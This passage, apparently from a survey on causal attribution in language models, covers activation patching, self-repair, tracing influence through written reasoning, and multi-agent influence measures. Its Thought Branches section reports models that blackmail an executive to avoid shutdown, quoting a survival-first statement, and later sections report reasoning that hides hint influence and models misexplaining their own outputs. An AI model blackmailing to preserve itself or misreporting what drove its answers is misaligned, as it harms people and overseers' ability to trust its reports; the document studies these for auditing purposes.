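Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component. *H* is the average curvature, or second derivative, of the outcome over the values in the four runs. In a real model, the changes are vectors and *H* is a matrix. The size of the interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region.

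For example, suppose the outcome is the square of the residual stream, and the stream is 0 at baseline. The component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. Together they give an outcome of 9, and separately they give 1 and 4, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 = 4. The formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, because the second derivative of a square is 2.

The bound explains why the two rankings almost matched when the prompts differed by one word. When activations change only slightly, the interaction must be small. The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and the bypass are additive.

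Some benchmarks use Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer so that researchers can check their methods against the right answer. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component tested. A patching method could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still miss important heads in a trained model.

### Patching several components

Adding up the effects of single components does not give the effect of patching them together. For components A and B, the difference is:

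extra term = damage from both − damage from A − damage from B

Larger sets have an extra term for every group of two or more components. Three components have four such terms, and the 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million.

In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Ablating one early MLP lowered the outcome by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects, because each MLP partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

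The extra term can also be negative. In the name task, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with values from the corrupted prompts lowered the outcome by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the circuit heads' outputs lowered the outcome more in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

This happens because the other 118 heads change roles. They help the model when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the outcome by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the outcome by 1.08.

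### Self-repair

Other components can partly make up for an ablation, an effect known as *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues studied it in 2023 by ablating one layer at a time while a model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as prompts about which sport a person plays. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

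Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

Later studies found several possible mechanisms. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of the effect to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies what remains. In one small model, some repair occurred even after ablation of a head in the last layer, where no later component could have compensated.

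*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines GPT-2 small's name circuit. Ablating the circuit's three name movers lowered the outcome by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main components are working. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it can all be the same. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once without them:

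score = size of effect without the main components − size of effect with them

The score is zero for an irrelevant head and above zero for a backup. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that only examined the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the result depended on removing the right heads.

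Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components don't switch on at all. They say that these components oppose the main signal all the time, and an ablation removes the signal that they were opposing. To test this, they varied the signal gradually in four models that judged whether statements were true. If λ is the strength of the signal, a component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

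contribution = own part + γλ

The signal has its normal strength at λ = 1, is absent at λ = 0 and is reversed at λ = −1. If a component's own part is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 normally and +1 when the signal is absent. Someone who measured only those two points might think the component had started helping because the signal was gone.

Of the 81 small parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to the parts' contributions at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at strengths in between fairly well. But the researchers chose parts that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions may differ among other parts. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

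*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found opposition that fades after an ablation. As ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt were removed one at a time, the heads that suppress copying became almost inactive and the backup response grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not make those backups contribute more, so their response to the full ablation seems to depend on indirect paths too.

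### Working rules for patching

An auditor should patch in both directions and report the results for individual prompts as well as the average. The auditor should also test groups of components, not just single ones. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every group is impractical even in a small model. It takes less computation to remove the components with the largest effects and then test the rest again, as Gong and colleagues did.

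Single-head scores don't reliably show which heads are backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three heads whose interaction suggested a backup role had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of another head, which had little interaction, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent.

The auditor should also state which replacement prompt they used, because it can determine which components appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda tested both replacing a name and adding random noise to it. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, replacing the name revealed one of the three name movers and neither of the two heads that detect duplicates. Adding noise revealed no name movers and one duplicate detector. It also made another head that normally helps with the task appear to hinder it, probably because the model never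 encounters such noise in ordinary text.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones, which keeps the prompt realistic. But a realistic replacement can fail to change the property that a component responds to. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, both prompts still contained a repeated name, and noising ranked L5H5 outside the top 26 heads. L5H5 ranked second when the replacement prompt had no repeated name.

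## Influence that passes through a language model's written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Each token it writes depends on the prompt and on all the text it has already written, so a word in the prompt can influence the answer through thousands of later tokens. The written working is a mediator, like the corridor agent's memory. Researchers can swap it between runs, much as they patch activations, but they only need to copy text.

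### Why words in the prompt score low

Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 10, and asks how many she has left. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 10 = 26", then answers 26, which it can copy from its own working. If we change 12 to 13 in the prompt but keep the working, the model will probably still answer 26, so direct attribution gives the 12 a score near zero. If we make the same change and let the model write new working, it should answer 29.

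Unlike the light in the corridor, the prompt is still visible when the model answers, so the prompt's score can be above zero. But in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that reasoning tokens "absorb attribution mass" and keep it from reaching the original input. The scores then show that the answer came from the model's reasoning, but not which inputs influenced that reasoning.

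*Tokengeist* (2026) measured this loss in conversations between users and AI agents. When information reached a reply through one intermediate turn, ordinary attribution gave a score above zero to fewer than 20 per cent of the turns that the information came from. Tracing each intermediate turn back through its own context kept the figure above 50 per cent at every distance. Some true sources still scored zero, so even this method can't show that a turn had no influence.

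### Adding up the paths through the text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE, which follows influence back through the model's own text:

1. For each sentence the model wrote, score all the earlier text with an ordinary attribution method. This includes both the prompt and the model's earlier sentences.
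2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1. Put the results in a matrix *A*, with one row for each sentence.
3. Add up the influence along every path, as Ameisen and colleagues did for features inside a model. The total influence is *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹.

The table uses an example with a two-sentence prompt, one reasoning step and an answer. Each row shows how much one piece of the model's text depends on earlier text.

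| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The total influence of each sentence on the answer is its direct score plus its share of what passes through the step:

- sentence 1: 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77
- sentence 2: 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.23

Sentence 2 matters three times as much as sentence 1 by direct scores. Including the reasoning step reverses the order, making sentence 1 more than three times as important as sentence 2.

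Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct scores and ignoring the model's own text. They inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematical word problems and measured *coverage*, the proportion of the original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Across four models and five attribution methods, CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement was 40 per cent. Its coverage was slightly worse in the other three, which all used integrated gradients.

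Coverage assumes that every original sentence matters about equally, which won't be true of every problem. In a second test, Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the recorded output became less probable. CAGE's ranking did better in all 80 comparisons, by 11 to 16 per cent on average.

The method has several limits:

- It is linear, so it can pass on credit for information that the answer didn't use. Suppose a reasoning step says "Anna has 36 pencils and lives in Leeds", and draws equally on two prompt sentences. If the answer draws 0.8 on that step, each sentence gets 0.4, although Leeds had nothing to do with the answer.
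- It leaves out negative influence. A sentence that made the answer less likely scores zero. Walker and Ewetz made this choice because negative scores can cancel or grow unstable as they pass along the paths.
- The scores for the prompt always add up to 1. They would do so even if the model had memorised the answer and would have given it whatever the prompt's details were.

### Explaining a response that is already written

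Three methods from 2026 extend this approach. One of them, FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, traces importance back through the reasoning one step at a time. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that FlashTrace runs more than 130 times as fast as earlier methods, and that tracing back even one step improves the scores.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. It adds up all the paths, as CAGE does, weighting each according to its length, and it also keeps only positive scores. In one example, a police officer's cap was important evidence for the model's response. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd, because the evidence reached the response through many weak paths.

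DeltaTrace allows negative scores. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model on the original prompt and again with the prompt tokens of interest masked. Both runs score the same recorded response:

*F* = sum of log *p*(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

The method divides the difference in *F* between the two runs among the masked tokens, so that their scores add up to that difference. It works backward through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but at each operation it uses the actual change between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. On the model Qwen3-8B, its rankings beat FlashTrace's on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test like Walker and Ewetz's.

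CAGE, FlashTrace, VTRACE and DeltaTrace all explain a fixed response, which affects what their scores mean. In DeltaTrace, if *F* covers only the answer, the reasoning stays fixed and the scores leave out any influence that passes through it. If *F* covers the whole response, a prompt word's score also reflects how much more probable it makes the recorded reasoning. An instruction to use British spelling could then score highly because it makes the recorded text far more probable, even if the model would reach the same answer without the instruction.

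CAGE and VTRACE follow paths to the answer only through the reasoning that the model actually wrote. To find out what the model would have written and answered with a different prompt, we have to generate the reasoning and answer again from that prompt.

### Replacing one sentence of the reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affected its answer. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. For each sentence, they ran 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new one, then compared the two distributions of answers.

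An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. By that measure, calculations mattered most. But forcing an answer blocks any influence a sentence would have had through later reasoning. When the model could continue, plans and expressions of doubt, such as decisions to go back and check something, mattered more than calculations. This may be because the plan already determines the calculation, so resampling the calculation changes little.

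Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by keeping the text fixed and preventing later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation would be weak if much of the influence were indirect, but noise in the resampling would also lower it.

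A replacement sentence may mean the same as the original, so Bogdan and colleagues kept only replacements with a different meaning. Even then, the deleted idea can reappear a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measured a sentence's *resilience*. They resampled the reasoning from that sentence onward, looked for the closest match to it in the new text and, if the match was similar enough, resampled again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds until no match is similar enough.

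One test of this method used a scenario in which a model that manages a company's email receives information that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing in their reasoning after about one to four rounds of removal. Removing these statements completely had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while removing plans had a larger effect.

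The result for plans is hard to interpret. Macar and colleagues measured the effect only in runs where the idea never reappeared. A model that commits blackmail usually writes down a plan for it, so keeping only the runs without a plan also tends to remove the runs with blackmail. Plans would then seem important even if the model had already decided when it wrote them. The near-zero result for survival statements is more informative, although a concern for survival could still affect the model's activations without appearing in its text.

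### Replacements the model could have written

Many experiments on written reasoning insert text that the researchers wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with *on-policy replacement*, which uses a sentence the model could plausibly have produced at that point. They sampled many continuations of the text so far and picked a sentence with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

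Researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that had led to blackmail, or to exposing an executive's affair to others. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model elsewhere mostly had almost no effect on the behaviour. On-policy sentences, which the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning, had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 11 per cent of on-policy sentences were not reflected in the text immediately after them, compared with 24 to 28 per cent of the others.

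On-policy sentences also fit their context better than handwritten ones. "However, that's speculative" refers to the sentence before it, whereas "But I'm not sure" would fit anywhere. Some of the difference may therefore come from how specific the sentences were. The advantage doesn't hold in mathematics, where the model ignored 32 per cent of on-policy sentences but only 9 per cent of handwritten ones.

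Handwritten text can also have very large effects. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without inserted text, the expected item, such as Einstein, appeared more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a decision to leave that item out, with an absurd reason, it appeared in 26 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8 per cent of those from two Qwen models. This insertion dictated the answer, while Macar and colleagues' sentences only raised doubts. An auditor who inserts a mild handwritten sentence and sees no change should try on-policy replacements before concluding that the reasoning doesn't matter.

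### Moving reasoning written under a hint

A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. To see whether the reasoning still carries the hint's influence, Macar and colleagues moved it to a prompt without the hint. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked one piece of reasoning that reached B without mentioning the professor. They then:

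1. cut the reasoning off after its first sentence
2. pasted that sentence after the same question without the hint
3. let the model continue 100 times and counted the B answers
4. repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The share of B answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the reasoning, and no single sentence caused the change. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

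The experiment has an important weakness. Macar and colleagues selected each text because it reached B, and any argument for B is likely to make B more probable when pasted into another prompt, whether or not the model saw a hint when writing it. The model sometimes reaches B without a hint, so they could have pasted in that reasoning the same way and compared the two curves, but they don't report doing this. If unhinted reasoning produced the same gradual rise, the shape of the curve would show how arguments for B build up in general, and would not be evidence about hints in particular.

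Selecting only the hinted texts that reached B also exaggerates the size of the effect. Suppose a hint raises the share of B answers from 20 to 40 per cent, and the answer depends entirely on the reasoning. If we moved a random sample of the hinted texts to the prompt without the hint, the model would answer B 40 per cent of the time. The pure indirect effect, which is the change from replacing only the reasoning, would be 20 points. If we moved only the texts that reached B, the share would rise to nearly 100 per cent, a change of about 80 points.

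The frequency of "Wait" is better evidence that hints change the reasoning, because Macar and colleagues counted it across all the texts they collected, but it doesn't show how much of the change in answers came from the reasoning.

The result can also change a lot if the hint stays in the prompt. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas and looked for *consequential* steps, which change the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. They found at least one such step in 58 per cent of responses when the prompt had no hint, but in only 15 per cent when it had a hint. In their example with a hint, the model was almost certain of its answer from the start, so no later step could make much difference.

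This doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues. A hint in the prompt and reasoning written under that hint may each be enough to produce the hinted answer, just as seeing green and remembering green were each enough for the OR agent. While the hint remains in the prompt, replacing a reasoning step has little effect, but the reasoning can still change the answer once the hint is removed.

### Direct and indirect effects of a hint

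Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured a hint's pure direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer by exchanging reasoning between the hinted and unhinted prompts. They analysed questions on which the hint changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Selecting questions where the answer changed probably makes the effects larger than they would be for all questions. In their main set-up, the model always picks its most probable token, so each prompt leads to one piece of reasoning. Unlike Macar and colleagues, they didn't have to choose among several texts for the same question.

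They used three hints:

- *Professor* states that a Stanford professor favours an answer.
- *Metadata* gives the answer in XML, a format for labelling data.
- *Black squares* marks the correct option in several worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the model an answer to justify, while the squares are subtle enough to act through the reasoning.

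Two larger models gave less uniform results. For Llama-3.3-70B, the indirect effect differed from zero with every hint. For Qwen-3-32B, it was above zero with the professor's hint on StrategyQA but below zero with metadata on both datasets tested. Qwen gave the hinted answer after seeing the metadata, but moving its reasoning to a clean prompt made that answer less likely. The metadata's direct influence must therefore have outweighed the effect of the reasoning.

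Another of their tests keeps the hint and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the hint wasn't enough without the reasoning. These are the results for Qwen:

| Hint | Answers that changed, OpenbookQA | Answers that changed, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 31 of 55 (56%) | 13 of 110 (12%) |
| Metadata | 36 of 146 (25%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| Black squares | 47 of 65 (72%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

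The order of the hints fits the mediation analysis, with metadata relying least on the reasoning and black squares relying most. But three dots are an unnatural replacement, and that alone may have changed some answers.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and is therefore not always a justification written after the decision. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because a justification written afterwards would also produce an indirect effect. If the model settles on B as soon as it reads the hint and then writes an argument that ends "so the answer is B", that text will also lead to B in a prompt without the hint. Cutting the text off before it states an answer, as Macar and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

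Moving text also transfers only the words. The model recomputes its activations from the new prompt, so any influence the hint had through the original activations counts as direct. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, found that this influence can be substantial. They gave two models moral dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the dilemma's author was in the wrong, and compared the probabilities of each next token while keeping the response fixed. By patching activations, they found that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through line breaks, spaces and punctuation, where a reader would see no sign of the suggestion.

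### How often hints go unmentioned

In Im and colleagues' study, the suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent and a Gemma model's from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent. Im and colleagues searched the responses for keywords and read the matches. They found explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses and 4 of 500 Gemma responses. These are minimum counts, since a keyword search can miss some acknowledgements.

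Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether each text acknowledged the hint. On ARC-Easy, Gemma-3-4B switched to the professor's answer on 1,427 questions, and the judge found an acknowledgement in only 246 of them. Its individual judgements were unreliable. In 100 texts labelled by hand, it missed 11 of 16 acknowledgements and reported 9 that weren't there. These errors nearly cancel in the total count, but many of the texts classed as not acknowledging the hint may have been misclassified. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and found the same overall pattern.

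One response may not be typical of what a model writes. Among 16 samples of Gemma's reasoning, the chance that at least one acknowledged the professor hint was close to 90 per cent. More sampling helped much less with the metadata and black-square hints. An auditor who can rerun a model should therefore read several responses, but even 16 that don't mention a hint would not rule out its influence.

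### Names on résumés

Names on job applications can also affect a model's reasoning when the reasoning never mentions them. Macar and colleagues used hiring prompts from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, in which a model decides whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight résumés for which Qwen3-8B's decision often varied between runs. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a white or Black man or woman, then collected 500 responses for each version.

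They grouped sentences with similar meanings and resampled from each sentence to estimate its effect on the decision. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance by 7.5 points, perhaps because it clarified that the decision was about an interview, not a hire.

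Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men, though the correlation was modest (0.25). This matches the direction of bias found in earlier work. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect. This mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

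The 77.5 per cent figure probably overestimates how much the reasoning caused. The regression used recorded responses without resampling, so it can't separate sentences that changed the decision from sentences that reported it. Macar and colleagues point out that "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a refusal 99 per cent of the time but has almost no effect of its own. If the name affected the model's decision before it wrote such a sentence, the regression would still count the sentence as a mediator.

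An auditor could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of the reasoning written for one name, changing any names and pronouns to match the other candidate, and having the model continue from that reasoning to a decision about the other candidate.

### Can a reader pick out the steps that mattered?

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to find the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, defined here as the probability of the final answer after the step minus the probability before it. They estimated each probability from 50 rollouts. In one response to a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to consider whether it had made a mistake, in two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first check, of the problem's set-up, had no effect.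 The second, of one point's coordinates, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

In the main test, which used mathematics problems and a small model, only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential. Language models that read the responses did better than chance at finding these steps, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But on problems similar to the training data, the best score was only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow.

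Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. When the final answer was wrong, 55 to 60 per cent of the 0.5 per cent of steps that these models rated highest were consequential, which is about the most that the noise allows. When the final answer was right, only 8 to 16 per cent were, compared with a possible 72 per cent. Consequential steps may be easier to find when the answer is wrong because they are often where the model states its answer, which a reader can find without understanding the argument.

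The study didn't test human readers, and larger reasoning models may write differently. Still, it gives an auditor reason to distrust a judge's identification of the step that determined an answer, especially when the answer is correct.

A step can also be necessary and still have an advantage of zero, just as redrawing an agent's decision shows no effect if the agent always decides the same way. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression one part at a time and gets every part right in every resample. Bogdan and colleagues filter for replacements with a different meaning to handle such cases, but a model that nearly always writes the same thing produces few of them.

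Asking the model what influenced it is cheaper still. After inserting a decision to leave out Einstein, Hao and colleagues asked the models why he wasn't on the list. These are the rates at which the models gave the inserted reason:

| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave a different explanation, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because the number of follow-up questions matches the total number of responses, including those that kept the item. This can't explain the low rates for Qwen3-8B, which dropped the item in at least 86 per cent of its lists.

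## Influence that passes through other agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. An action can then determine the group's outcome without appearing in the input of the agent that makes the final choice. It may instead have changed what an intermediate agent did, or changed an environment the agents share.

Suppose agent A inspects a machine and sends agent B the message "safe" or "unsafe". B writes a summary, and agent C reads only that summary before deciding whether to start the machine. B's summary matches A's message 90 per cent of the time. C starts the machine with probability 0.95 after a "safe" summary and 0.05 after an "unsafe" one. We can change A's message and either let B respond or hold B's summary fixed:

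| A's message | Chance of starting, B free to respond | Summary fixed at "safe" | Summary fixed at "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Effect of A's message | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Direct attribution at C's decision holds the summary fixed, so it assigns zero influence to A's message. The message's total effect is 0.72, which is its effect on the summary (0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80) times the summary's effect on C (0.90). Each extra relay as reliable as B would multiply the total effect by another 0.80. Five more relays would reduce it to 0.24, and an auditor would need many more reruns to detect it.

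Agent A can influence agent C without sending a message. If A unplugs a machine's temperature sensor, C sees a missing reading but not the action that caused it.

### How far one agent shifts another's policy

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence by comparing two versions of an agent's policy: its policy given what another agent did, and its policy averaged over everything the other agent might have done. They used the score as a reward, to train agents to coordinate. If A takes action *a* and B responds with *b*, the score is:

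influence = Σ_b *p*(*b* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*b* | *a*) / *p*(*b*)]

Here *p*(*b*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *ã*) *p*(*ã*), summed over A's possible actions *ã*, and every probability is conditioned on B's current observation. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between B's policy given A's actual action, *p*(*b* | *a*), and B's average policy, *p*(*b*). It is zero when the two policies match.

In the chain, B's "action" is its summary. If A sends each message half the time, B's averaged policy is 0.5 for each summary. After A sends "safe", the influence is:

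0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

A's influence on C is zero by the same formula, because C's policy given the summary is the same whatever A sent.

The score also depends on how often A sends each message. If A sends "safe" 99 per cent of the time, B's averaged policy is almost the same as its policy after "safe", so the influence of a "safe" message falls to 0.0005 bits, while an "unsafe" message scores 2.4 bits. B still responds to each message as before, so switching the message still changes the chance of a "safe" summary by 0.80. An auditor should therefore not assume that a routine message with a low score doesn't matter.

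Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which agents gather apples. In one, an agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple. A second agent that couldn't see the apple changed its plans when the first one moved, so the movement worked as a signal. When the researchers gave agents a separate channel for messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, so averaging over a whole run could hide those moments.

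Delayed influence can escape the measure altogether. Jaques and colleagues hold the listener's recurrent memory fixed as well as its observation, in order to remove any dependence on earlier steps. Suppose A tells B the colour of the corridor's light at step 0, and B turns at step 10:

- Just after the message, B walks forward whatever it heard, so the score is zero.
- At step 10, B's memory already holds the colour, and the calculation keeps that memory fixed, so the score is zero again.

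If we instead rerun the corridor from step 0 with each message and compare B's policies at step 10, B's chance of turning left is 0.95 with one message and 0.05 with the other, and the score is 0.71 bits. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their coordination measures, which cover only two consecutive steps and so miss messages that take several symbols to convey.

### The part of an effect that other agents carry

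An input may strongly influence another agent's action without changing the outcome. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) measure how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through chosen agents. Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can override it. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the reason may be that the recommended treatment was better, or only that the recommendation would have prompted the clinician to step in.

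The calculation uses three versions of the same run:

| Run | Action under study | Chosen agents' later actions | Other agents' later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | recorded | recorded | recorded |
| Alternative | alternative | free to respond | free to respond |
| Mixed | recorded | copied from the alternative run | recorded |

The *agent-specific effect* is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the recorded run. It resembles the pure indirect effect, with the chosen agents' whole sequence of later actions as the mediator.

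An ordinary path-specific effect can give the wrong answer here. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different treatment would change the patient's condition and therefore what the clinician does later. If we block the treatment's effect on the patient to isolate the clinician's part, the patient's condition never changes, so neither does the clinician's behaviour, and the result is always zero. If we leave that path open, we can attribute an effect to the clinician even if they never override the AI. The mixed run avoids both problems because it copies the clinician's actions from a run in which the patient's condition did change.

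Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, this effect cannot in general be identified from logs or from experiments on separate runs. This is because of the recanting witness problem, in which the calculation needs the same patient's condition under two treatments. They therefore assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a larger random number never produces an earlier value, whatever the circumstances. The equation for the corridor agent's turn satisfies this assumption if left is ordered before right.

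With two possible actions, reversing the order makes no difference. With three, the choice of order can determine the answer. Suppose an agent moved down from a square where up, down and straight were equally likely, and we ask what it would have done on a square where it goes up or straight with probability 0.5 each:

- If the order is up, down, straight, moving down means that the random number was between 1/3 and 2/3. On the other square, the agent would have been equally likely to go up or straight.
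- If the order is up, straight, down, the random number was above 2/3, so the agent would certainly have gone straight.

Logs are not enough to determine which order is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any order, some model satisfying the assumption reproduces the observed probabilities exactly.

They tested how much this matters with six simulated agents that had to spread out evenly over three end points. In 500 failed runs, they found 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rate of random moves for each agent was off by up to 5 percentage points. Assuming the wrong order could cause large errors, although assuming the exact reverse of the right order caused relatively small ones.

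One study used a sepsis simulator to examine 9,197 alternative actions with total effects of at least 0.8, at several levels of the clinician's trust in the AI. With trust at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. When the clinician never overrode the AI, the effect through the clinician was zero, as it should be, but a path-specific version of the measure was still positive. The trend also held for five other randomly chosen orders. The 40 per cent figure covers only actions chosen for their large total effects, so it would probably differ for other actions.

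### Dividing an effect between agents and the environment

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's whole effect between the agents' later actions and the environment's changes of state:

total effect = effect through all agents' later actions − reverse state effect

The *reverse state effect* starts from the alternative run, keeps every agent's later actions as they are, and undoes the action's own effect on the environment. In one simulated case, the patient's treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the chance of success would have been 0.82. The calculation is:

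1. The recorded run failed, so its outcome is 0.
2. In the mixed run, the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but both agents then act as they would have after the alternative. The chance of success is 0.374, which is the effect through the agents.
3. In the alternative run, the chance is 0.82. The reverse state effect is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446, and subtracting it adds 0.446 to the total.

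The agents' part is a pure indirect effect and the environment's part is a total direct effect, so the formula includes any interaction in the environment's part.

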